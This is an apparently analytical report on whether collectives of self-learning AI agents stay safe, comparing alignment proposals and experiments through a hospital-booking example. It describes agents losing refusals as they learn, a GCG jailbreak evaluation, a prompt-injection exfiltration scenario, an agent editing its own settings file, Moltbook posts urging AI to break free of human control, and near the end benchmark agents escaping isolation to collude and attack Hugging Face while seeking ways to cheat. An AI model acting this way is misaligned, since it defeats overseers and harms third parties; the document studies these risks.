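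The paper's example shows how an agreement can leave someone out. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which another person is in prison. The model trained by negotiation recommends guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily as a way to ensure the innocent person's release. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's, but it does not ensure the release, because the client may refuse. The experiment shows that training can make a model better at writing proposals that reconcile two positions. It did not test whether the model would protect a third party when doing so made agreement harder.

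### What the critics doubt

Critics of organic alignment complain that the theory is too vague to test. Softmax does not explain how an engineer could distinguish an agent that has adopted the group's goals from one that cooperates because it currently benefits from doing so. The two would behave alike until circumstances changed. The biological examples are also weak evidence that rules can't work for people who build AI, because evolution has no designer who could have written rules for cells.

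Some critics want agents that follow a precise specification and accept correction, and they do not see how social games would produce such agents. Shear agrees that his method would not, and says this is deliberate. In his view, any fixed description of goodness is only a model, and it will fail in situations far from those its writers imagined. He thinks an AI much more capable than people will be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it. If he is right, the hospital would have no complete specification to test the agents against. It could still test narrower properties, such as whether they ask before deleting a booking.

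Another doubt is that the research may mainly make agents more capable. An agent that learns to predict what others want and to form alliances can use those skills to help a patient or to manipulate one. Softmax describes its plan as growth in capability that leads with alignment, but it has not yet published an experiment showing that alignment comes first.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail, but he replied to one critic that its failures resemble cancer, while failures of control resemble coups. An agent that serves one master becomes dangerous all at once if it turns on that master or if the wrong person takes charge. In an organic group, individual members go wrong from time to time and the others contain them. On this account, an AI that tries to take over everything would already be cancerous. Shear also concedes that every agent has to keep realigning itself, and that any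 step in doing so can be a mistake.

Those mistakes could add up. Suppose each of the hospital's 100 agents readjusts its goals once a week, and one adjustment in 10,000 goes badly wrong. That makes 5,200 adjustments a year, and the chance of at least one bad failure in that time is about 41%. The harm then depends largely on how quickly the other agents notice. An agent that writes a harmful procedure into the shared library can pass it to the other 99 the same day, whereas a cancerous cell passes its mutations only to its own descendants. The critic who prompted Shear's reply made the related point that such defences are weak if attacking is much easier than defending.

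The cancer comparison also holds only if people are part of the body. A group of agents could be loyal to one another and see patients as a burden on the schedule. Agarwal admits that human cooperation has produced mass slavery and factory farming, and that AI agents might learn to conceal their motives faster than people do. Organic alignment is supposed to grow out of mutual dependence, so it may be weakest where agents no longer need people. Shear answers that alignment is always local, and that an agent should belong first to the people closest to it. In the hospital, agents would then work alongside patients as well as staff, and patients would be able to tell when an agent had stopped acting in their interest. An immune system made only of other agents might react quickly to harm within the group but miss the harm to a patient who has lost an appointment.

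## The view that each system should stay small, local and answerable

The fifth view does not require an AI system to care about anyone. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, propose "civic care", in which people and institutions practise care with AI as one of their tools. Unlike Softmax's organic alignment, which depends on what agents come to value, civic care depends on whether the people a system affects can inspect it, correct it and switch it off.

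The idea comes from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases. Someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the work and finds out how the recipient responds. In the last phase, "caring with", people do all this together in a way that builds trust. Green and Tang (2025) use "civic" to mean that the main outcome, ahead of profit or engagement, is that affected people can take part in decisions. A hospital system that filled every slot but gave patients no say in how would fail this standard.

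Care ethics began with relationships such as that between nurse and patient, so it may seem too intimate and partial to guide machines. Tang and Green's Civic AI project argues that these apparent weaknesses make good limits for AI. A system should have one bounded purpose, as a carer attends to particular people, and should accept being shut down, as a good carer steps back when no longer needed. The project admits that a bounded system can become insular, and that one willing to be corrected can become passive. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the approach as an addition to technical safeguards, which it calls indispensable.

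### Six principles for a system that keeps learning

Attentiveness means finding out what the people closest to a problem see and institutions miss. This is hard for a system that learns from its own records, because the records leave out people who gave up. If the hospital's agents learn from completed bookings, the data will not include a deaf patient who could not use the phone line, and the agents may conclude that the line works well. Before each round of learning, the hospital would have to contact some of the patients who abandoned a booking.

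Responsibility means deciding who is accountable and what happens if they fail. Tang and Green would use an "engagement contract", agreed before launch, which names an owner, sets deadlines and lists the conditions that pause the system. The supplier would deposit money that pays out automatically after a breach, though small community projects could use mutual insurance instead. The hospital's contract would need to name a person accountable for each type of procedure the agents add, since no person wrote those procedures.

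Competence means that the system works in practice and that its failures are small. A new procedure first runs in "shadow mode", producing decisions that nobody carries out. The system then uses it for a few patients, and returns to the old procedure if the new one breaches a limit. This is close to the second view's update gate, except that the community writes many of the tests.

Those tests are part of responsiveness, which means that people harmed by an outcome can contest it and force a repair. Suppose the agents delete a patient's second booking as a duplicate, although it was for her interpreter. The hospital restores the booking, and she turns her case into a test that every later version must pass. The correction then lasts even if the agents get new weights or a new library.

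Civic AI proposes that a failed community test should pause the system automatically, which could cause many false alarms. If patients have written 200 tests, and each wrongly fails 1% of the time, a weekly run has an 87% chance of at least one false failure. Rerunning a failed test before pausing would cut the chance of a false pause to about 2%, provided the errors are random.

Solidarity means cooperation between organisations and the freedom to leave. The hospital would share its tests with other hospitals and keep its data in an open format. Leaving gets harder as the agents learn, because after two years they may have recorded that a patient needs a ground-floor room and can't come on Tuesdays. Patients should be able to take this information with them, along with their appointment history.

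Symbiosis means that a system stays local and can hand over its work or end. The hospital could let the agents' mandate lapse after a year unless a committee of patients and staff renews it. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI*, a system should put the health of relationships above its own survival. This is the opposite of the theory that agents will learn to care by having to keep themselves alive. But if the staff have forgotten how to manage bookings themselves, the committee will have to renew the mandate. The hospital might run one clinic without agents for a day each month so that staff can still take over the work.

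### Many small systems

Tang and Green call each system a kami, after the Shinto spirits that watch over particular places. The kami of a river does not manage the forest. On this model, the hospital would replace its collective of 100 agents with perhaps ten collectives, each serving one clinic and keeping its own library. The remark that duplicate bookings can be deleted would then stay in the eye clinic's library, even if an agent saved it without the words "in the eye clinic".

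Splitting the system doesn't necessarily reduce the average harm. Suppose any library has a 2% chance each year of acquiring a procedure that wipes all the bookings the library covers. One shared library covering 1,000 bookings has a 2% chance of losing them all. Ten libraries covering 100 each have an 18% chance of at least one loss, if they fail independently. The average loss is 20 bookings a year in both cases, but splitting replaces a rare disaster with more frequent small failures. This is usually better for the hospital, because staff can repair a small failure and warn the other clinics. The hospital gains much less if all ten collectives use the same model and make the same mistakes.

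Public deliberation is slow, so Civic AI divides decisions into two lanes. In the slow lane, an assembly of affected people sets the rights, the forbidden actions and the conditions for a pause. In the fast lane, the system acts and updates itself within those terms without the assembly approving each change. A patients' assembly that met twice a year could govern a collective that makes 2,000 changes a week.

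This approach is weakest when agents gain an ability that the assembly did not foresee. If the assembly meets in January and July, and the agents learn to merge patient records in April, the contract may not cover merging until July. The contract should therefore block any new kind of action until the assembly has considered it, even though this would delay some useful ones.

### Limits on what each agent can do

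Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a more technical argument for small parts in their position paper, *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They call an agent bounded, with respect to a set of goals, if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions prevent it from achieving all of them perfectly or without cost. A bounded agent can still be excellent at one thing. A calculator, for example, is close to perfect at the arithmetic it supports but can't prove a theorem. Hyland and colleagues would build large systems from such agents and specify what each may read and do, and what it must record.

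They warn, for example, against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at once. A hidden instruction in the web content could make such an agent send the data to a stranger. The hospital could instead have one agent read incoming email, another look up records and a third send messages. If a patient's diagnosis reached an advertiser, investigators could start with the agent that sent it and trace the diagnosis back through the logs. They could then repair one agent or connection and leave the rest running.

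*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) is less optimistic and describes accountability in multi-agent designs as still weak. Suppose the email agent accurately reports that a patient wants "everything" sent to his daughter, the records agent supplies everything, and the third agent sends it, including psychiatric notes the patient had forgotten about. Each agent has followed its specification. Limits make harm easier to attribute when an agent breaks them, but they help much less when the fault lies in how the agents are combined. Hyland and colleagues themselves list liability for such harm as an open problem.

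They also recognise that the agent coordinating the others could become so powerful that it recreates the single large system they want to avoid. They suggest several coordinators that have narrow mandates and check one another. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so it is unclear how much capability such a design would sacrifice.

The two proposals use "bounded" differently. Tang and Green mainly limit what a system is for, while Hyland and colleagues also limit what its parts can do. A booking agent built on a leading general model has a narrow purpose, but it may still be able to break into other computers. OpenAI's agents also had a limited task when they attacked Hugging Face. The hospital would be safer with both kinds of limit, for instance if it sent its reminders using a small model that can't write code.

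### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

The best-known case for civic care comes from Taiwan, where scammers in 2024 used AI to fake the faces and voices of trusted public figures in online advertisements. In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang described the response, an Alignment Assembly. The organisers texted 200,000 people chosen at random, then selected 447 by lottery, presumably from those who replied, to match the population's make-up. The participants met online in 44 groups of about ten. AI transcribed and summarised the discussions but made no decisions.

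The groups discussed how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable when a fake causes financial loss. According to Tang, 85% of participants endorsed the main package of recommendations and the rest said they could live with it. Civic AI reports that legislation followed within months. Taiwan now requires social media advertisers to prove their identity and has a joint-liability law for scam advertisements. Tang says that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

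These figures come from the method's leading advocate, who doesn't explain in the speech how the advertisements were counted. If the figures are accurate, the new legal duties probably caused most of the fall, and a government could have imposed those duties without an assembly. The assembly still did something valuable by finding rules that people with different views would accept. Civic AI also cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta redirected the scam advertisements to nearby places without such rules. A local system can similarly solve its own problem by passing it to its neighbours, as the hospital's agents would if they shortened their queue by sending difficult patients elsewhere.

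The assembly provides evidence about human deliberation but did not test learning agents, because the AI only helped people talk and nobody had to keep a changing system within the agreed terms. Tang also described online sessions in which hundreds of agents, each taught one person's views, deliberated together, and 85% favoured aligning AI through democratic processes over fixed values. These sessions are closer to a collective of agents, but they show only what the agents agreed on, and their owners might not have accepted the result.

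### Could small systems survive competition?

Plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade, raised the main objection to this view in a published conversation with Tang. A more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer towards situations in which it will have still more influence. Plex therefore expects a capable system that can reshape itself to outgrow its bounds, and expects companies with less bounded systems to earn more. This can happen without any single step looking like a breach. People hand over one decision after another for convenience, and it is easier to hide how far a system has gone than to find out. If a rule required each powerful AI to look after a community, the AIs that used the fewest resources to do so would outcompete the others.

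Tang replied that companies did stop making Freon, a profitable coolant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex answered that those companies had reasonably good replacements and switching cost them fairly little, and that nobody has held back a technology as important to economies and states as AI. Tang disputed the point about replacements, saying that governments agreed to phase out Freon before the alternatives were economically viable at scale, and that the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Plex's point about importance still seems right for the most capable AI, although it matters less for hospital software, which a health service can refuse to buy. Civic AI proposes using government purchasing in this way, by requiring systems for public use to be open to audit.

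Tang also replied that bounded systems can last if defence becomes easier than attack, so that many small communities can resist an aggressor together. But Tang conceded that if nobody can punish a system that ignores these limits, those who devoted nothing to their communities will win. Civic care would then depend on enforcement from above the local level, which it does not provide. Plex and Tang agreed that something stable at the top has to stop the worst outcomes, but disagreed on how to achieve this. Plex still doubted that bounded systems would hold at high levels of capability.

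In a separate online discussion, one critic complained that the framework assumes each AI is already mostly aligned. Tang agreed that making a single agent loyal is a different problem, and said that civic care addresses conflict among agents that are already loyal. Another participant defended the bounded approach by arguing that constantly retraining one enormous model may use so much energy that a group of specialised learners does better. If so, competition might favour smaller systems, but this is a conjecture. Civic AI describes its framework as only "partial protection" against an unbounded system.

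### When small systems connect

Small systems may also start to act as one large system, even though nobody built one. Suppose the hospital's booking system is not allowed to read medical notes, and its pharmacy system is not allowed to contact patients. The booking system requests a list from the pharmacy system of patients whose medicine makes early appointments difficult, and uses it to choose their slots. It now holds medical information that nobody allowed it to have, although each system kept to its own purpose. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes the general point that agents proven safe separately can behave unsafely as a group.

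Tang and Green want local systems to share warnings and common standards, so some connections between systems are unavoidable. The hospital could treat each new connection as a new system, with its own purpose, tests and end date, and require the people affected on both sides to agree to it. This would be manageable for ten systems, which have 45 possible pairs, but 100 systems have 4,950, so somebody would have to decide which connections need close review. Civic AI leaves open who draws the boundaries of "local" and who may take a problem to a higher level.

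## Does safety wear away when a collective learns from itself?

The five views call for different amounts of human involvement. How much a collective needs depends partly on what would happen without it. Wang and colleagues gave the most pessimistic answer in February 2026. They claim that a society of agents cannot improve itself continuously, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once, so a collective that keeps learning in isolation must become less safe. By isolation they mean that no person labels data, corrects the agents or otherwise intervenes.

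The claim matters to the hospital too, even though its agents talk with staff and patients all day and so are not isolated in the everyday sense. If the agents learned from their own records and nobody checked the lessons, little information about what people want would reach the learning process.

### From isolation to decay

In each round of the process that Wang and colleagues model, the agents produce a batch of texts, and training then makes each agent more likely to produce texts like those. Let $\Theta_t$ be the state of all the agents after round $t$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal distribution of outputs, which fully reflects human values. The agents are isolated if

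$$P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t,\pi^*)=P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t).$$

Knowing what people want does not help predict the agents' next state if their present state is already known. This makes the process a Markov chain, in which the past affects the future only through the present.

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, here the amount that the agents' state reveals about human standards. The agents cannot learn anything new about those standards from one another, just as a photocopy cannot restore a line that was missing from the original.

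To get from there to an actual loss, Wang and colleagues turn to sampling. If a behaviour has probability $p$ and a batch contains $N$ texts, the chance that the behaviour does not appear in the batch at all is

$$(1-p)^N\le e^{-Np}.$$

Suppose one in every thousand of the hospital's records shows an agent telling a nurse about a worrying reply, such as "it hardly matters now". A batch of 1,000 records will contain no such case about 37% of the time, and a batch of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. Some of the most important safe behaviour is rare because emergencies are rare.

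When a behaviour is missing from the batch, training has no example with which to maintain it, and Wang and colleagues assume that it fades. If neither the behaviour $A$ nor anything similar appears, they assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)]\le(1-\eta)\,P_t(A)+r_N,$$

where $\eta$ is the share lost in the round and $r_N$ is an allowance for error. With $\eta=0.1$ and no error, a behaviour that was missing from seven batches in a row would fall to 48% of its former probability.

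Wang and colleagues measure lost safety as the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the agents' actual one. This divergence grows as safe behaviours fade, whether the agents do something unsafe instead or concentrate on the safe behaviours that remain.

### What the proof leaves open

The inequality allows the agents' information either to stay constant or to fall. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that people want agents to ask before deleting. If the agents' original training gave them the right habit, the outsider can learn the answer, which is one bit of information, from their behaviour. If each round of learning copies the habit exactly, the full bit remains after 20 rounds. If each round instead has a 5% chance of reversing the habit, 0.71 bits remain after one round and about 0.01 after 20.

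Agents can also behave better without gaining information. Wang and colleagues let the agents choose which of their own texts to train on, as long as the choice depends only on their present state. Suppose the hospital's agents ask before 80% of deletions, and their library contains a rule to always ask. They could use the rule to discard half of the records in which they failed to ask. The remaining records would show them asking 89% of the time. If training reproduced that share and the agents repeated the process, the figure would be 94% after the second round and 97% after the third. The agents would follow the rule more reliably, but they would have learned nothing new about what people want, because the rule was in their library from the beginning.

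The decay therefore depends on the added assumption about training, which is less certain than the inequality. For a behaviour with probability 0.001 and $\eta=0.1$, the formula implies a decline only if $r_N$ is below 0.0001, and the paper gives no reason to expect an error that small. The assumption also applies only when everything similar to the behaviour is missing from the training batches. An agent that often alerts nurses about falls or medication might keep alerting them about worrying replies, even if no batch contained one.

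A simple model suggests that concern about rare behaviour is still reasonable. Suppose each round of training exactly reproduced the frequencies in its batch. A rare behaviour's average probability would not fall, because rounds in which it appeared two or three times would offset the rounds in which it was missing. But a behaviour that reached zero could never return. With batches of 1,000, a behaviour that starts at one in a thousand has a 91% chance of disappearing within 20 rounds. With batches of 5,000, the chance is still 63%, even though the first batch is very unlikely to contain no examples of it.

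But the same calculation applies to harmful behaviour. An unsafe habit that starts at one in a thousand is just as likely to disappear. The agents already ask before a deletion 99% of the time, and that habit would probably become universal. Sampling favours whatever is already common, so it would tend to make a mostly safe collective more uniform. That uniformity would be dangerous mainly in unusual situations.

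The divergence does not distinguish that danger from harmless uniformity. Suppose two wordings of the request for permission are equally good, and ideal agents would use each half the time. If the real agents come to use one of them 99% of the time, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx1.61\text{ nats}.$$

This divergence is nearly nine times the 0.181 nats for agents whose rate of asking falls from 99% to 80%, yet it leaves no patient worse off. So a proof that the divergence grows does not by itself prove that the agents do more harm.

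The engineers could also keep a store of examples so that known safe behaviour is not lost. They might record 50 cases in which an agent rightly alerted a nurse, lock them, and add them to every batch of 1,000. The behaviour would then make up at least 4.8% of the training data in every round. Nobody would have to intervene after the start, and the next state would still depend only on the present one, since the store is part of the state. Such a collective is isolated under Wang and colleagues' definition, yet it keeps the information in the store. Their theorem does not apply to it because the theorem covers agents that train only on what they have just produced.

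*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of threats to agents that update themselves, casts doubt on such remedies. It describes mixing safety data into training as only temporary protection for a collective that trains on its own output, because the feedback the agents keep receiving pushes them towards harmful behaviour. This is a serious practical objection, but the survey makes it about defences designed for a single episode of training. Replaying stored safety data every round would counter that pressure every round, though experiments would have to show whether it was enough.

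The survey also describes an economic reason for decline, which it calls the safety tax. If safety training makes a model somewhat worse at reasoning, a process that selects for performance will tend to select against safe behaviour. This could happen even if batches were large enough to include every behaviour. For a hospital that prioritises short queues, it may be a greater danger than behaviours going missing from small batches.

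Wang and colleagues add an analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system cannot decrease. Their proof does not use the analogy, and they apply it inconsistently. They describe unsafe output as disorder that somebody must remove, but they also attribute endless repetition, which they call "perfect order", to the same law. Because the analogy can fit both outcomes, it does little to predict either.

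The strongest part of the argument is that an isolated collective cannot discover new facts about what people want. The store of examples would preserve January's lessons, but the agents could not learn from it in April how patients feel about merged records. That is a good reason to keep people involved, whether or not the old lessons fade. Wang and colleagues go further, describing safety as "always vanishing" in their title and calling the decay "a systematic inevitability". But in the corollary that concludes their proof, they claim only that isolated learning "typically" moves towards degradation.

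### Twenty rounds with a small model

Wang and colleagues tested the claim on agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model with about eight billion weights. They ran two kinds of loop for 20 rounds each.

One loop retrains the model. A questioner agent writes questions, a solver agent learns by answering them, and the questioner learns from the solver's results to write better questions. The other loop accumulates memory. In each round, one agent discusses a topic with all the others, and the system saves a summary of the discussion in a memory that later rounds use.

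After each round, the researchers tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, applying GCG to each, an automated attack that searches for extra text that will make a model comply. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether the attack had succeeded, and a separate scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) to rate how harmful the answers were. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions.

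In the retraining loop, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. The memory loop lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents' summaries repeated and reinforced factual mistakes. This is plausible, since a summary is more likely to leave out the doubts about a claim than the claim itself.

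These results are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it. The attack was already producing quite harmful answers at the start, scoring 3.6 out of 5, so the experiment shows a vulnerable model becoming more vulnerable rather than a safe one becoming unsafe. The rise of 0.5 could also be partly noise, because the experiment used only 50 requests. If scores vary between requests by about 1.5 points, the difference between two separate averages of 50 has a standard error of about 0.3. The comparison should be somewhat more reliable than that, because the experiment used the same requests throughout and averaged over the agents.

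The experiments also don't test the mechanism in the theorem. In the retraining loop, agents learn from rewards, whereas the theorem concerns agents that imitate samples of their own output. The memory loop doesn't change the weights. Nobody measured whether rare safe behaviours went missing from the samples, or whether those were the behaviours the agents lost.

The greatest weakness is that Wang and colleagues report no control run, such as the same model trained on an equal amount of text by people. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows how much a control could matter. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its score on TruthfulQA dropped from 36.6% to 18.7%. Without a comparison, this drop would look like strong evidence that models deteriorate when they learn from other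 models.

But the researchers then trained the original model on the same number of posts from Reddit, and its score fell to 21.4%. With lighter training, the Reddit version did slightly worse than the Moltbook version, at 20.9% against 23.1%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training on social media posts, whoever writes them. The fall in truthfulness that Wang and colleagues observed might similarly come from further training of any kind. The Reddit result also shows a risk in relying on outside correction, because human data can make a model worse when it is unrelated to the behaviour people want to protect.

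### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-like site where AI agents, mostly built on OpenClaw, post, comment and vote. Wang and colleagues describe it as a closed ecosystem and present six cases as signs of the predicted decay. In the best known, agents joined an invented lobster religion, "Crustafarianism", and wrote scriptures for it. In others, agents added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, discussed a symbolic language that people would struggle to read, and applauded a post called "Wake the Machine" that urged AI to break free of human control.

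The researchers chose these posts to illustrate their categories, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour was or whether it increased. Some also fit the categories poorly. An agent that writes scripture for a lobster god may be playing along with a joke. When one agent published what appeared to be a secret access key, others replied with jokes, but they also advised replacing the key at once and warned against using it. Wang and colleagues classify this as a collusion attack, although a careful person would have given the same advice.

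Moltbook was not isolated either. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) relays findings by security researchers that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents, and by journalists that people could post directly in an agent's name. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people interfered. OpenClaw agents normally wake about every four hours, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a low value means regular posting.

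Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human involvement, and the rest were unclear. Crustafarianism began with an irregular account. WinWard, the account that posted "Wake the Machine", was one of four that together wrote about a third of all comments in the network's first days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on one post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that they belonged to a coordinated bot farm. Posts from such an account are very weak evidence of how agents develop when left to themselves.

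Li's method is indirect, because an agent may post irregularly for technical reasons. A 44-hour shutdown allowed a partial check. The operators reset every agent's access, so people had to reconnect their agents by hand, and irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards. Posts hostile to humanity dropped from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. Li takes this as a sign that people had been prompting such posts, though they may just have gone out of fashion.

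The agents may not have learned much from one another anyway. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents returned one another's attention only about 1% of the time. Later studies disagree about how much the agents influenced each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found only modest drift and little convergence. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities. These findings could both be right if agents copied the style of a forum without becoming more alike overall. Neither study shows that the agents became less safe.

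There is some evidence that agents correct one another. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and found that those containing instructions drew more replies urging caution than other posts did. But they identified both the instructions and the cautions by keywords, so a post that contained the word "use" could count as an instruction. They also could not tell whether any agent carried out the instructions. The study suggests that agents on Moltbook did not accept everything they read, but it provides little evidence about whether the cautions prevented harm.

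### Better evidence from agents that learn from experience

Shao and colleagues provide firmer evidence of decline, mostly from single agents. They examined four ways an agent can change: through its weights, memory, tools and workflow. The agent that refused less often after saving coding strategies also carried out more harmful coding requests, with the success rate of those requests rising from 0.6% to 20.6%. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had avoided before.

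When the researchers tested self-trained models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety fell gradually, much as Wang and colleagues would predict. A customer-service agent that learned through memory instead behaved well for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated abruptly by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The timing means little because this was one simulation with 10 test questions at each check. Judging by the records, though, the agent plausibly deteriorated because it drew a bad lesson from a single success, not because anything went missing from a sample.

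In a related test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained past actions and the feedback on them. One medical agent had learned that reassuring patients works well. When a user said they had been shot, it reassured them and suggested deep breathing. Several leading models of 2025 put past success above the interests of the user or their employer in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the memories. Because the agents did not collect these memories themselves, the test is better evidence of how memory can mislead an agent than of how often it will.

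Across eight models and 25 test cases, agents created or reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This rate is high, but it is not evidence of decline because there is no earlier figure for comparison. When the researchers hid malicious code in 371 copies of public software projects, even the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. The danger in this test came from outside, so isolation would have protected the agents.

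Shao and colleagues also tried simple fixes. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. For workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety at the step that chooses among answers. They gave one self-trained model extra safety training and told agents to refuse outside software that seemed unsafe.

| Route | Measure | Without the fix | With the fix |
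|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools | Refusals of software with hidden malicious code | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The fixes helped, but none of the first three restored the original level of safety. Extra training brought only a small gain, so the store of safety examples, which uses a similar idea, may also help only a little. But the researchers gave this training after the model had changed, while the store would be used throughout learning.

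Other researchers have since looked for the same decline. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keeps the agents' weights fixed while they collect experience from ordinary web tasks, or from harmless household tasks in a simulated home. It compares how often harmful requests succeed before and after the agents gain this experience, and reports safety degradation. The hospital's agents also learn mostly from harmless work, so this design resembles their situation more closely than training on attacks would.

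*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison by pairing each learning agent with one that used the same model but could not update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a simulated user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The learning agents first did ordinary tasks, during which they could change their instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both kinds of agent new tasks in which a useful habit might cause harm. In one case, an agent had written a tool that removed private details only when asked, though it should have removed them by default.

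The researchers searched for safety tests that the learning agent would fail and its partner would pass. This greatly exaggerates the contrast in the main results, where the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and their partners failed none. A fairer comparison includes every candidate test the search tried. Over 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their partners failed 833 times (24%). The search still favoured tests that would expose the learning agents, so even this eight-point gap may be too large.

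Learning also made the agents more capable. In the selected tests, they completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for their partners. If the hospital refused to let its agents learn, they would therefore be less useful. The tests involved no attackers, so the study supports the worry that ordinary requests for speed and completeness can make an agent less safe. But it did not test an isolated collective, because each agent learned alone and users gave feedback throughout.

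The two OpenClaw incidents that Sheth and colleagues relay, the lost instruction to confirm and the self-edited settings file, are harder to weigh because neither account includes a comparison. They illustrate how such changes can happen, but not how common they are. The first is the photocopy problem in a single step, since the agent could not recover the instruction from a summary that omitted it. This happened without many rounds of learning or other agents, and the program could have avoided it by keeping such instructions outside the text it condenses.

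### Where safety held

Liu and colleagues tested an anchor that kept three small models about as safe as before while they improved themselves without fresh contact with people. The experiment was short and the models did not learn from one another, but the result is the closest thing to a practical counterexample to the claim that isolated improvement must erode safety.

Learning also sometimes coincides with safer behaviour. Only the agent that could not learn failed in 242 of the candidate tests that Das and colleagues tried, compared with 514 in which only the learning agent failed. Agents vary from one run to the next, so chance explains some cases of both kinds. Failure rates also differed greatly between models. Among the selected tests, agents built on Kimi K2.5 failed 61% and those built on GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30%.

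This evidence gives the hospital reason to expect some decline in safety if its agents learn without correction, especially while they are rewarded for speed, but it does not rule out preventing that decline with internal safeguards. None of these experiments followed a large collective that retrained on its own output for months, which is the case that matters most, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

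### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better test would start with a model that resists attacks well, so that it has some safety to lose. Researchers would copy it into many small collectives and divide them into five groups that differ only in what they learn from.

| Group | What the agents learn from in each round |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing |
| Isolated | Their own output |
| Isolated with a store | Their own output and a fixed set of safety examples |
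| Human text | An equal amount of ordinary writing by people |
| Reviewed | Their own output, after people have corrected a sample |

Each group would need at least 10 collectives, because a single run can go wrong by chance. Each collective should learn for at least 100 rounds. The researchers would repeat the experiment with a larger model and with different batch sizes.

Before the experiment starts, the researchers would train the agents in several safe behaviours, each appearing at a known rate, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 records. They would test each behaviour by staging the situation that calls for it. For example, they could show the agents 1,000 worrying replies from patients and count how often the agents alert a nurse, which would give the rate to within about three percentage points. They would also stage harmful requests to find out whether a loss of rare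 safe behaviour comes with more harm or only with less variety.

If Wang and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the isolated group should lose its rarest safe behaviours first, and larger batches should delay the loss. If the cause is pressure to perform, batch size should matter little, and safety should decline faster in collectives rewarded for speed. The researchers could check this by rewarding speed in half of each group. If safety declines just as much in the human-text group, the main cause is probably further training in general, and learning from other agents is not especially dangerous.

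The comparison between the store and the human review matters most for the hospital. If the group with the store stays as safe as the reviewed group, isolation does not by itself destroy safety. If safety declines in the group with the store but holds steady in the reviewed group, people have to keep correcting the agents even to preserve old lessons. Halfway through, every group should also start a new task, such as merging patient records, for which the store contains no examples. If a collective keeps all its old habits but merges records carelessly, it still needs people to tell it about new risks.

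## Do safe agents make a safe collective?

A collective could do harm even if learning never weakened any agent's safe habits, because agents can do things together that none of them would or could do alone. As an example, people most often cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

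The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, so many of the counts are approximate.

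### The message board

Each task required an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't lead to the text. Agents with impossible tasks often looked for a way to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents on a server from which they all installed software. On 8 July one agent realised it could leave messages there and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

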